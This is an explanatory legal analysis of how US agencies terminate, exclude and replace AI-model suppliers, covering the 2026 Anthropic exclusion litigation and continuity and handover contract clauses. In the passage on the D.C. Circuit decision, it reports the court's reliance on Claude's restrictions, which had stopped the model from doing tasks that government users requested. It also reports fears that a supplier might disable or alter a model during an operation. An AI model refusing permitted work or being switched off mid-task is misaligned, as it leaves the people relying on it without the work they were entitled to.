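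The officer must also genuinely assess the supplier's performance. In *Schlesinger v. United States* (1968), a company was late in delivering Navy caps, but the Navy ended its contract because of pressure from a Senate subcommittee. The Court of Claims found that the lateness was a pretext and converted the default termination into a termination for convenience. *McDonnell Douglas v. United States* (1999), part of the A-12 litigation, narrowed this protection to terminations unconnected to the supplier's performance. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes an instruction from above concerning some AI suppliers, but such an instruction does not by itself prove a default.

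### Building a wind-down into the termination

Termination normally ends the supplier's duty to perform and the agency's duty to buy more at the same time. The supplier of a hosted model could then close the agency's accounts within the hour, and staff might lose saved prompts, logs and a version of the model tuned on agency data before anyone had copied them. The non-commercial clause requires the supplier to hand over certain unfinished work and related information, but the commercial termination paragraph has no such requirement.

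The officer can avoid an abrupt stop by setting a later effective date or by terminating only part of the contract. In non-commercial contracts, the Federal Acquisition Regulation has long required a termination notice to state the effective date, the extent of the termination and any special instructions. For example, an officer who signs the notice on June 1 can make the termination effective on July 31, and the supplier must keep performing until then.

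Giving notice with a later effective date is riskier under the standard commercial clause. The clause requires the supplier to stop immediately, and its payment formula counts only work performed before the notice. If a supplier kept a model running for two months after the notice, the formula might not clearly cover those months. A signed modification that sets an end date and a price for the remaining service avoids the problem, but the supplier has to agree to it. If the supplier refuses, the officer can delay the notice until the wind-down is nearly over, or send one that covers only part of the contract.

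Partial termination often suits AI better, because the dangerous function may not be the one the agency needs during the wind-down. The benefits agency could end the model's recommendations at once and keep read-only access to old results while staff export them. Suppose that access accounts for 20% of the $1 million monthly price:

| Wind-down after month four | Cost of service, before charges |
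|---|---|
| Stop everything at once | $4 million |
| Keep everything for two more months | $6 million |
| Keep only read-only access for two more months | $4.4 million |

The lower figure is realistic only if the contract prices the two functions separately. Otherwise the parties must negotiate how much of the work has ended, and the supplier may want more than 20% because some of its costs do not fall when use does. In non-commercial contracts, a supplier can request a higher price for the continued portion after a partial termination. Neither method obliges the supplier to train a successor, which requires paid handover terms. An exclusion order may leave no time for either method.

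Contracting officers should be careful not to terminate more of a contract than they need to, because they cannot reverse a termination on their own. For non-commercial contracts, the Federal Acquisition Regulation allows reinstatement only with the supplier's written consent and a written determination that the government needs the items and would benefit from reinstatement. A supplier whose model has become the only way to process claims could ask for better terms in exchange for its consent.

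### When the model's supplier is a subcontractor

When a model is part of an integrator's product, the agency sends the termination notice to the integrator, and the model's maker generally has to seek payment from the integrator.

A partial termination is difficult if the contract does not list the model separately. In that case, the agency could ask the integrator to substitute another model. Under the commercial clause, both sides must agree in writing to any change in terms. In a non-commercial contract, the contracting officer may be able to order the substitution under the changes clause, with a price adjustment.

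The private agreement between the integrator and the model's maker affects how much the agency owes. Suppose the integrator promised the maker $3 million for a year and has paid $1 million when the agency ends the model's part of the work after four months. The integrator may claim the other $2 million as a charge resulting from the termination. The agency can object if the integrator could have cancelled the commitment or used the capacity for other customers. Part 49 is stricter for non-commercial contracts, where an integrator that left a suitable termination clause out of its subcontract cannot make the government pay more as a result.

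A wind-down also has to cover the model's maker. The commercial clause requires the integrator to make its subcontractors stop immediately, so an agency that keeps the integrator's product for two more months may still lose access to the model on the first day. The modification or partial termination notice should specify which model access must continue and until when, and the officer should confirm that the integrator's agreement with the maker lasts that long.

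## Orders that bar a supplier from government systems

A supplier whose contract is terminated can still bid for the next one, and its model may keep running inside an integrator's product. An exclusion order targets the supplier itself and can stop an agency from buying the company's products and the agency's contractors from using them in agency work. Congress has created three powers to issue such orders to deal with supply-chain risk, roughly the risk that someone will tamper with a product before or after the government gets it. The Pentagon used two of them against Anthropic in March 2026. A court in California struck down one exclusion, and a court in Washington upheld the other.

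### The Pentagon's own power

The oldest of the three, 10 U.S.C. 3252, is a Defense Department authority covering national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, for commanding forces or in weapons. It applies only to the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it.

Judge Rita Lin set out the steps required to exclude a supplier in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available." The secretary must also tell congressional committees which milder measures the department considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a joint recommendation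 from senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

The statute does not require the secretary to warn the supplier or hear its side first, so it needs no exception for urgent cases. Lin thought Congress was thinking mainly of foreign saboteurs, who generally have no right to a hearing.

An exclusion can apply to contractors that put the supplier's technology into a national security system. It does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to a contract, and it gives the secretary no power over other agencies or a contractor's unrelated business.

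If the secretary limits disclosure of the reasons for an exclusion, the statute bars review in bid protests and in federal court. An analysis in Lawfare argued that Anthropic could get around this bar in several ways. As it turned out, the government filed its whole record on the public docket, and Lin reviewed the designation in full.

### The power every agency head has

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gave the head of each executive agency a similar power, now in 41 U.S.C. 4713. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the agency head must make the same two findings, that the action is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is available, and must specify which procurement actions the agency may take. These include refusing to contract with the supplier and barring it from subcontracts on the agency's work.

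This statute defines the risk more broadly. It may come from "any person," so an agency doesn't have to show that the supplier is an adversary. The risk includes extracting data or otherwise manipulating a product to disrupt or manipulate its operation.

The supplier has more procedural protection, at least on paper. The agency head must normally notify it and give it 30 days to respond before making the determination. If "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, the agency head may act first and hear the supplier as soon as practicable afterward. The supplier has 60 days from notification to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which is the only court that may review the action.

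### Exclusion and removal orders

The 2018 act also created exclusion and removal orders, which contractors know mainly through FAR clause 52.204-30. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, recommends an order and must discuss less intrusive measures in its recommendation. The supplier has 30 days to oppose the recommendation. The secretary of homeland security then decides for civilian agencies, the secretary of defense for the military, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

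These orders can require agencies to remove products they already have. Under the clause, contractors may not supply or use a barred product in performing the contract and must impose the same rule on subcontractors. Contractors must also check the government's contracting website for new orders at least every three months and report a barred product within three business days of finding it. The official who issued the order can waive it, for example when an agency cannot perform a critical function without the product.

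| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Exclusion and removal orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of defense or of a military department | Head of any executive agency | Homeland security, defense or intelligence chief, on the council's recommendation |
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person | Any person |
| Less intrusive measures | Written finding that none is reasonably available | The same | Discussion in the recommendation |
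| Notice to supplier | Not required by the statute | Before the decision, with 30 days to reply | Before the order, with 30 days to reply |
| Urgency exception | None needed | Notice and reply can come afterward | None |
| Reach to contractors | Work on national security systems | Work for the agency | Contracts the order covers, including subcontracts |
| Waiver in the statute or clause | None | None | Yes, from the issuing official |
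| Court review | Barred if the secretary limits disclosure | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Wind-down period | None | None | None; the order can set dates |

None of the three statutes gives an agency a set period to phase out a product. Section 4713 lets an agency exclude a supplier faster in an emergency, but it has no matching provision for an agency that needs the product for a few more months. Officials who want a wind-down have to write it into the order or the memo that implements the order.

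The actions listed under the first two powers also concern who may receive a contract or subcontract, and do not include ending an existing contract. To do that, a contracting officer still has to use the termination clauses.

### How the Anthropic dispute began

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work were looser than its commercial ones and permitted, for example, offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. After 18 months of vetting, the department granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while those limits were in place.

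The limits became a problem in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

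On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. At a meeting on February 24, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept it. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

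At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, although agencies "like the Department of War" would have six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Anthropic was to keep serving the department for up to six months. Neither post cited a statute.

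Many civilian agencies acted right away. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared platform the same day, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders. By the end of the following week, Claude was no longer available on the Treasury Department's systems.

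The legal paperwork came after the announcements. On March 2, the next business day, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, completed a four-page risk memo. It warned that the company might disable or alter its model during a military operation, and it described Anthropic as increasingly hostile in the press. Hegseth signed the designations on March 3. Anthropic received two letters the next day, one citing section 4713 and the other section 3252. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that it received the section 4713 determination itself on March 19.

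Because two statutes were involved, the company filed cases in two courts on March 9. It sued in San Francisco over the section 3252 designation and the February announcements, and petitioned the D.C. Circuit over section 4713.

### An injunction in March and no stay in April

Lin ruled first, on March 26. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) blocked both announcements and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. The government had never before applied that designation to a domestic company. Lin wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude." She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had probably denied it due process.

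The injunction did not require anyone to use Claude, and it allowed the department to move to other suppliers as long as it followed the ordinary rules.

In the other case, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the challenge (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, order of April 8, 2026). Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao issued the order without a dissent. They did not decide whether the exclusion was lawful, and they said that Anthropic had raised substantial challenges and would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they regarded that harm as mainly financial, and weighed it against the burden of forcing the military to "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor" during an armed conflict.

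Judge Lin thought that an agency could stop using a product while a court blocked the label on its supplier, but the D.C. Circuit thought that lifting the exclusion would in practice make the department keep using Claude, directly or through contractors. Lin's view fits a direct contract better, since an agency can leave the product switched off. But if contractors have built the model into their own products, the department may need some power over subcontractors to get rid of it.

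### Judge Lin's August judgment

On August 27, Lin, of the Northern District of California, granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, deciding them without a trial because the undisputed facts were enough. Lin held that the section 3252 designation broke the law in several ways.

Lin wrote that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk, because the statute is directed at covert acts and the company had openly insisted on contract terms. The department had also skipped steps. Michael had written the risk assessment that the under secretary for intelligence should have provided. Hegseth had signed a statement that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any such measures.

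By then the government had mostly dropped its original account of the danger. Anthropic had submitted evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. Its evidence also showed that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government offered no evidence contradicting this. Instead, the government argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws and that it could no longer trust the company. Lin answered that the department decides when to install a new version, so this worry could not justify acting before Anthropic had a chance to reply.

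The government also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Lin held that the designation should be set aside and that a permanent injunction was appropriate, and refused to grant even a seven-day administrative stay.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers. On a separate claim about unauthorized sanctions, Lin distinguished agencies that had made a final decision to stop using Claude, such as Treasury and the State Department, from those that had taken only interim steps. Anthropic lost that claim against the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had suspended access "until further guidance." The VA was still liable for violating the company's constitutional rights, so wording an order as a temporary pause gives an agency limited protection.

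### The D.C. Circuit's September decision

The appeals court heard argument on the section 4713 exclusion on May 19. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Katsas as worrying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work." Judge Rao called the model "a fundamental black box." Judge Henderson openly criticized Hegseth's decision.

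The D.C. Circuit divided in the same way on September 25, when it rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. The court held that the department had "ample support" for its finding of risk. It cited the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. It also cited a recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which had left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed.

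The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the department had promptly told Anthropic that it was excluded and why, then given it a fair chance to object. In the majority's view, the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) summarizes the result as approving an immediate exclusion on urgent national security grounds.

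Henderson dissented. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary in a litigation database, says the dissent was based on the definition of supply-chain risk. As printed, the summary says Henderson argued that Anthropic did meet the definition. That would make little sense in a dissent, so the sentence is probably missing a "not."

The two courts can both be right because the statutes set different tests. Section 3252 requires an adversary planning sabotage, and it is hard to describe a company that openly restricts its product that way. Such a company fits more easily under section 4713, which covers a person who may "manipulate" how a product works. But this reading of section 4713 is broad. Most AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, and a majority opinion that counts such refusals as evidence of risk gives agencies grounds to exclude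 many of these companies. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, criticizes the decision for widening the range of conduct that counts as a risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority, considering much the same events, concluded that the government had reacted to the company's position on a contract.

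### Appeals and the position in December 2026

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still undecided when the article appeared on November 20, and no ruling had been publicly reported by early December.

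In the California case, the government had appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Anthropic's status therefore depends on the customer. The section 4713 exclusion remains in force, so the Pentagon can refuse to buy Claude and keep it out of contractors' work for the department. Contractors may still use Claude for other customers. The section 3252 designation and the president's government-wide ban failed in court in California, and civilian agencies have no valid exclusion to rely on unless they issue their own. They can still decline to buy Claude, as they could any other product.

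### Whether six more months of use undercut the claimed danger

The Pentagon called Claude an unacceptable risk to national security but arranged to keep using it for up to six months. Anthropic pointed to this contradiction in its March motion to the D.C. Circuit, Clearinghouse reports. In its April order, the court did not address the contradiction. It treated longer dealings with Anthropic as a serious burden on the military without mentioning the department's own planned phase-out.

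Lin did not count the phase-out as evidence against the government, but did find other conduct by the government inconsistent with its fears. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply the same model. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos.

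A phase-out can be consistent with some kinds of danger. If the department feared that Anthropic might plant a flaw in a future version, it could keep the version it had already tested, refuse updates and replace it over several months. If it feared that Claude would refuse an order in battle, it could move the most critical work off Claude first. Only the original claim, that the company might switch the model off in the middle of an operation, fits badly with six more months of use, and the government stopped defending that claim.

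The phase-out is better evidence against urgency, because a department that can keep using a product for 180 days can usually spend 30 of them hearing from the supplier. The government could answer that it needed to block new contracts immediately while existing uses were phased out, and the D.C. Circuit majority accepted the immediate exclusion. Even so, Anthropic had to contest a decision that was already in effect. According to the docket, the company received the department's decision on reconsideration in early June, three months after the first letters.

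### Whether ordinary termination was the less intrusive measure

Everyone in the case agreed that the department could stop using Claude and hire another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help. The department could have removed the products from its systems under its normal contracting powers, and Lin thought the record did not explain why that would have been inadequate.

In court the government replied that its ordinary powers would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem, and cited a rule that already restricts subcontracts with debarred or suspended companies. But that rule exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items, which might include a standard version of Claude, and it applies only after an agency has begun a separate process against the company. The government's argument therefore has more merit than its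 record shows. A termination notice to Anthropic would not have removed Claude from an integrator's product, and changing each integrator's contract takes time and often requires consent.

By denying Anthropic's petitions in September, the D.C. Circuit majority left in place Hegseth's finding that no less intrusive measures were reasonably available.

An agency head who plans an exclusion with a phase-out can avoid much of this argument by addressing the direct contracts and the exclusion separately in writing. The agency can usually terminate its direct contracts for convenience, with an agreed final date. In the finding about less intrusive measures, it then has to explain only why it also needs to bar the supplier from future awards and from its contractors' work. If the agency also invokes urgency, it should explain in the same document why it can keep using the product for months but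 cannot wait 30 days for the supplier's reply.

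## Continuity plans for functions that cannot lapse

An agency that drops a model may have work that cannot wait for a replacement. Continuity of operations planning keeps such work going through a disruption. It starts with a list of mission-essential functions, the tasks an agency must keep performing, or resume quickly, in an emergency.

### How an agency decides that a function is essential

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets the method for identifying essential functions across the executive branch. Under FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Essential Functions Risk Identification and Management* (2024), officials first list their agency's main functions, the law that requires each one and what it produces. They classify work that can wait until an emergency ends as nonessential. They give every essential function a maximum tolerable downtime, the longest it can stop before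 the damage to the mission becomes unacceptable. The agency's leaders then approve the list, and officials review it every two years.

An essential function does not have to run continuously. A benefits agency might conclude that it can pause claims decisions for five days but leave general inquiries unanswered for a month. If one model supports both tasks, the agency needs a fast substitute only for claims decisions.

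A few functions must never stop, because they support one of eight national responsibilities, such as defending the country or protecting the economy. An interagency board reviews these "primary" functions, and the National Continuity Coordinator approves them.

Next, the official responsible for a function maps everything it needs, including staff, systems, data, sites and outside suppliers. The official records how long the function can continue without each supplier and whether the function can produce less for a while without failing. The agency must also tell suppliers that an essential function depends on them.

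FEMA offers a simple formula for comparing threats:

Risk = Likelihood × Vulnerability × Impact

Officials can rate likelihood, vulnerability and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. Suppose they see a roughly even chance of losing a model (3), have no substitute (5) and expect the function to miss its time limit (5). The score is 75 out of 125. A tested substitute might reduce vulnerability to 2 and impact to 4, for a score of 24. These ratings are judgments, so the scores are better for ranking threats than for measuring them.

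For unfamiliar threats, FEMA suggests planning for the loss of a resource instead of for each possible cause. This suits AI well because an agency can use the same plan for working without a model after a safety halt, an exclusion order or a supplier's bankruptcy.

### The time allowed for recovery

FEMA requires agencies to resume all essential functions within 12 hours of activating a continuity plan and to sustain them for at least 30 days, or until normal operations return. The Defense Department's Instruction 3020.26 (DoD, 2024) is stricter. It sets a recovery time "as near to zero as possible" and never above 12 hours, measured from the disruption, so any time officials spend deciding whether to activate the plan counts toward the limit.

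The instruction also requires alternate systems for when critical technology becomes "degraded, unavailable, or unreliable." A model that still runs but has started producing false information is unreliable, so the plan should cover that failure too. Each part of the department must test its continuity plan every year.

A recovery time objective is the deadline for restoring a resource that a function uses. FEMA applies the term to information and data, while contingency planning guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies it to system resources generally. Under the NIST guidance, the objective must normally be shorter than the function's tolerable downtime because staff also need time to process delayed work. If a function can stop for 12 hours and staff need three hours to catch up, the model or its substitute must be working within nine hours.

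These rules may change. In March 2025, the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* ordered a review of all national continuity policies within 180 days and described the government's categories of functions as "overlapping and overbroad." By early December 2026, there was no public report that FEMA had replaced its 2024 directive.

### The Pentagon's clause for essential services

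An agency's internal plan does not bind its suppliers, so the Pentagon uses a contract clause, 252.237-7023, and a companion notice to bidders, 252.237-7024. The department introduced the clause in March 2010, during the H1N1 influenza pandemic. The interim rule, the Federal Register's *Continuation of Essential Contractor Services* (2010), cites hurricanes, tornadoes, earthquakes, blizzards, floods and pandemic influenza. The department put the rule into force before inviting comments because it considered the need urgent. It expected suppliers to spend about two hours on each continuity plan, so it probably did not have elaborate plans in mind.

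Paragraph (a) of DFARS's *Continuation of Essential Contractor Services* (2010) defines a service as essential if interrupting it could seriously impair defense systems or operations. The commander responsible for the function, or a civilian equivalent, decides whether a service qualifies. Paragraph (b) requires a list of the essential services, which usually make up only part of the contract.

Paragraph (c) makes the supplier's continuity plan part of the contract. The supplier must keep the plan up to date, send changes to the contracting officer for approval and join drills when told to. Bidders submit the plan with their offers. Under DFARS's *Notice of Continuation of Essential Contractor Services* (2010), it must explain how the supplier would obtain essential people and resources for up to 30 days. It must also cover:

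- long events, such as a pandemic that comes in waves
- how long new people and resources take to arrive
- how the supplier finds and trains staff who can relocate or work from home
- how it alerts essential staff
- how it tells employees what it expects of them in a crisis

Most of these items concern people, and an AI company could address all of them without saying which version of its model it would keep running or on whose servers.

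The main duty, in paragraph (d), requires the supplier to perform the listed services in a crisis as the contracting officer directs and according to its plan, "notwithstanding any other clause of this contract." A supplier that expects to be unable to perform must give notice as soon as it can and use its best efforts to help the government maintain continuity. The clause does not specify whether a supplier that gives notice and uses its best efforts, but still cannot perform, has broken the contract.

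During public comment, two respondents asked about causes beyond a supplier's control, which often excuse late performance. In response, the department added the strict "notwithstanding" wording to the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2010) that October, and told suppliers that they could seek an adjustment to the contract. The interim version had the commander direct suppliers to activate their plans, but the department accepted a comment that orders to suppliers should come from the contracting officer.

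Under paragraph (e), the government may use federal employees, military personnel, other contractors or new contracts during a crisis, without waiting for the supplier to fail. Paragraph (f) requires the supplier to record its crisis costs separately and to report any change in them, normally within 90 days of being ordered to continue work. The two sides then negotiate a fair adjustment to the price, the schedule or both. Paragraph (g) requires the supplier to put the same terms in its subcontracts for essential services. If those services include access to a model, an integrator must bind the model's maker to the same terms.

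The clause has not changed since 2010, but the policy behind it has. The policy previously required suppliers of essential services to "be prepared to continue" them in a crisis. Since February 1, 2026, under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 37*, suppliers "must permit continuation" of those services. An agency could cite the new wording against a supplier that wants to cut off a model, although the supplier's duties still come from the clause in its contract.

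Many AI contracts probably do not contain the clause. DFARS's *Solicitation provision and contract clause* calls for it in all contracts for services that support mission-essential functions, but does not mention commercial purchases. Instructions for other clauses in the same part, including one on retired working dogs, do mention them. The clause therefore probably does not cover a model bought on standard commercial terms, or one acquired under an other transaction agreement that omits it.

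### Whether losing a model is a "crisis"

The clause does not define a crisis. When a respondent asked for a definition in 2010, the department replied that crises are too dynamic to define precisely. The contracting officer would tell the supplier when to activate its plan.

An agency could argue from this reply that a crisis exists whenever the responsible commander reasonably decides one does. The definition of an essential service supports this argument, because it depends on how harmful an interruption would be, not on what caused it.

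A supplier could answer that the department's examples were natural disasters and disease, and that the required plan mostly concerns staff who cannot get to work. It could add that retiring an old model with six months' notice is an ordinary business decision, and that if the government barred the supplier, the government created the emergency.

The agency has the better argument if a supplier cuts off access without warning during a military operation. The clause could then override a license term that allows the supplier to suspend service. The supplier's case is stronger when it retires a model on schedule, since the agency had time to prepare. The clause covers only services under the existing contract, so it does not require the supplier to keep a model available after the contract expires.

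Even if an exclusion order did create a crisis, the clause would be of little use. The agency could demand continued performance only from the company it had just barred, and the "notwithstanding" language overrides other contract clauses, not statutes or orders issued under them. Paragraph (e) would let the agency turn to other suppliers, but the agency would still need a legal basis for any award without competition.

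### Whether a hosted model is an "essential contractor service"

The clause covers services, but many agencies buy AI as a software license. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long described a service contract as one that directly engages a contractor's time and effort, mainly to perform a task rather than supply a product. A supplier could argue that its model answers requests automatically, without any employee performing a task for the agency. The clause's examples, such as operating ships and supporting bases, involve far more labor than providing a model does.

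But the definition also lists "support of vital systems," with ships as only one example. A company that hosts a model has to keep servers running, fix faults and control access every day. If the company stops, the agency has no copy of the model to fall back on. Hosted access therefore looks more like a service than a product.

The argument is weaker for a model installed on the government's own servers. The software resembles a product, and only the supplier's maintenance and technical help are clearly services. The agency also needs the clause less, because the supplier may be unable to switch the model off remotely.

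Agencies can avoid most of this dispute by listing "continued access to the approved model version" as an essential service before they award the contract. The supplier then has to plan for it and can include the cost in its bid.

### Three fallbacks for an intelligence-triage function

Suppose a military intelligence center receives 6,000 reports a day, of which 300 are urgent. A single model picks out the reports that duty officers should read first, and it finds 285 of the urgent ones. The officers can read 500 reports a day. The center loses the model at 6 a.m. and must restore the function within 12 hours. All these figures are assumptions.

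The center has prepared three fallbacks:

- **A second model.** It already has security approval and a connection to the center's data. Staff need four hours to switch to it and check its results. It finds 270 urgent reports a day. The supplier charges $50,000 a month to keep it ready and another $100,000 for a month of use.
- **Older software.** A keyword filter takes one hour to restart and costs $20,000 a month. It flags 2,000 reports a day, including 240 urgent ones, but cannot rank them. The officers can read only a quarter of the flagged reports, so they find about 60 urgent ones.
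- **Analysts.** The center needs six hours to call in extra staff. They work 40 shifts a day at $800 per shift and read 60 reports in each. They get through 2,400 reports a day, which contain about 120 urgent ones if they pick reports at random.

| Fallback | Time to start | Latest decision to meet the limit | Cost for 30 days | Urgent reports found each day | Loss compared with the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
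| Second model | 4 hours | 2 p.m. | $150,000 | 270 | 15 |
| Older software | 1 hour | 5 p.m. | $20,000 | 60 | 225 |
| Analysts | 6 hours | Noon | $960,000 | 120 | 165 |
| Older software with analysts | 6 hours | Noon | $980,000 | 240 | 45 |

All the fallbacks can start within 12 hours, but the older software alone would miss four out of five urgent reports. The center therefore needs a minimum output as well as a time limit. If the minimum were 200 urgent reports a day, for example, only the second model and the combination of software and analysts would meet it.

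The combination works well because the software removes two thirds of the reports and the analysts can read the rest. It is also the most expensive choice for a month. The second model costs $600,000 a year in standby fees even if the center never uses it, while the analysts cost nothing extra until the center calls them in. If a stop lasts only a few days, analysts may be cheaper overall.

The second model's advantage depends on work done beforehand. If it lacks security approval, it could take months to install, which is too slow for a 12-hour fallback. If both models run through the same integrator's platform, an outage of that platform would disable both. FEMA tells agencies to look for such single points of failure and create redundancy.

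### When protecting the function means keeping the model

In principle, continuity rules protect the function, not the system that currently performs it. The triage center has to find urgent reports, but no continuity rule requires it to use a particular model. If a tested fallback meets the time limit and minimum output, the center can stop using an unsafe or barred model and still comply.

This distinction fails when the center has no working fallback. If it has deleted the keyword filter, reassigned its analysts and never approved a second model, it can meet the 12-hour limit only by turning the old model back on. A commander could then cite continuity as a reason to keep using it. The Pentagon's 2026 exemption test for Claude also included whether an alternative existed.

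An agency's workload can also grow after it adopts a model. Before the center had one, it might have collected 2,000 reports a day, which analysts could read. Once it collects 6,000, the same staff cannot read them all without the model. Officials who still rely on the old staffing plan will overestimate how much work analysts can do if the model becomes unavailable. The center could collect fewer reports, but only if commanders have agreed beforehand which sources they can do without.

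Some continuity rules also aim to keep the existing system running. FEMA tells agencies to list the systems that support essential functions as high-value assets and to devote resources to protecting them. The Pentagon's clause, where it applies, requires the current supplier to keep providing its services. Both measures are sensible protection against storms and cyberattacks, but neither helps if the model itself is the danger, and an agency that spends its whole continuity budget on keeping one model available will have no way to work without it.

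The triage center could use its annual continuity test to find this out, by switching its model off for several days and counting how many urgent reports staff find. An afternoon-long test could be misleading, because analysts may be able to work much faster for a few hours than for 30 days.

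## Keeping the old service available during a handover

An agency with no working fallback may need its old model for a few more months while it brings in a replacement. Two standard clauses let a contracting officer require the supplier's support during that time. Clause 52.217-8 extends the service for up to six months, and clause 52.237-3 adds up to 90 days of help with the handover. These clauses apply only if they are in the contract, and many contracts for commercial AI contain neither.

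### The option to extend services

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.217-8 Option to Extend Services* (1999), the government may require a supplier to continue "any services within the limits and at the rates specified in the contract." The contracting officer exercises the option by written notice and does not need the supplier's consent. The officer can use it more than once, but the extensions cannot total more than six months.

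The rates can change only if the Labor Department revises its prevailing wage rates. An AI supplier therefore cannot raise its price when computing becomes more expensive or when the agency has no other supplier. The agency must still pay the old rate if the market price has fallen. At $1 million a month, the full six months cost $6 million.

If the contract caps monthly use, the words "within the limits" keep that cap in place during the extension, and tests that compare the old model with a new one count toward it. The words "any services" let the agency extend only what it needs, such as read-only access to old results, though this saves money only if the contract prices that access separately.

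Part 17 of the codified FAR calls for the clause in service contracts when an option is appropriate, so the contracting officer decides whether to include it. The officer also has to fill in a blank with the deadline for giving notice. The Department of Homeland Security's *FAR Class Deviation 25-36*, which introduced the overhauled option rules there, keeps the clause and the requirement to fill in the blank. If an officer writes "at least 30 days before the contract expires" and then sends the notice 20 days before, the supplier can refuse.

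Agencies should also compare bidders' prices for the extension when they choose a supplier. DARS's *5817.206 Evaluation*, a rule for the Pentagon's information systems agency, includes that price in each bidder's total. An agency that skipped this step may have to justify the extension as an award without competition.

### The continuity-of-services clause

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.237-3 Continuity of Services* (1991), the supplier acknowledges that its services are vital and agrees to train a successor, which may be another company or the government. On written notice, the supplier must provide phase-in, phase-out services "for up to 90 days after this contract expires."

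The supplier must also negotiate a plan with the successor in good faith. The plan sets out a training program and a transfer date for each division of the work, and the contracting officer must approve it. Throughout the handover, the supplier must provide enough experienced staff to keep the service at the required standard.

Most of the remaining duties concern those staff. The supplier must let as many of them as practicable stay on the job, show the successor the necessary personnel records and allow on-site interviews. If the successor selects some of them and they agree to move, the supplier must release them on an agreed date and negotiate the transfer of their benefits. These terms suit a guard force or a help desk, where the same people often stay on under a new employer. In an AI handover, the terms are useful mainly for the engineers who connected the model to the agency's systems.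 The clause does not mention data, logs, software or documentation.

The government reimburses all reasonable handover costs, plus a profit no larger than a proportional share of the profit under the contract. If the parties measure that share by time, a supplier that expected $1.2 million in profit over a 12-month contract could earn up to about $300,000 for the 90 days. Reimbursement covers only costs incurred after the contract expires, so a supplier that spends the last month of the contract documenting its connections for a successor gets nothing extra for that work under this clause.

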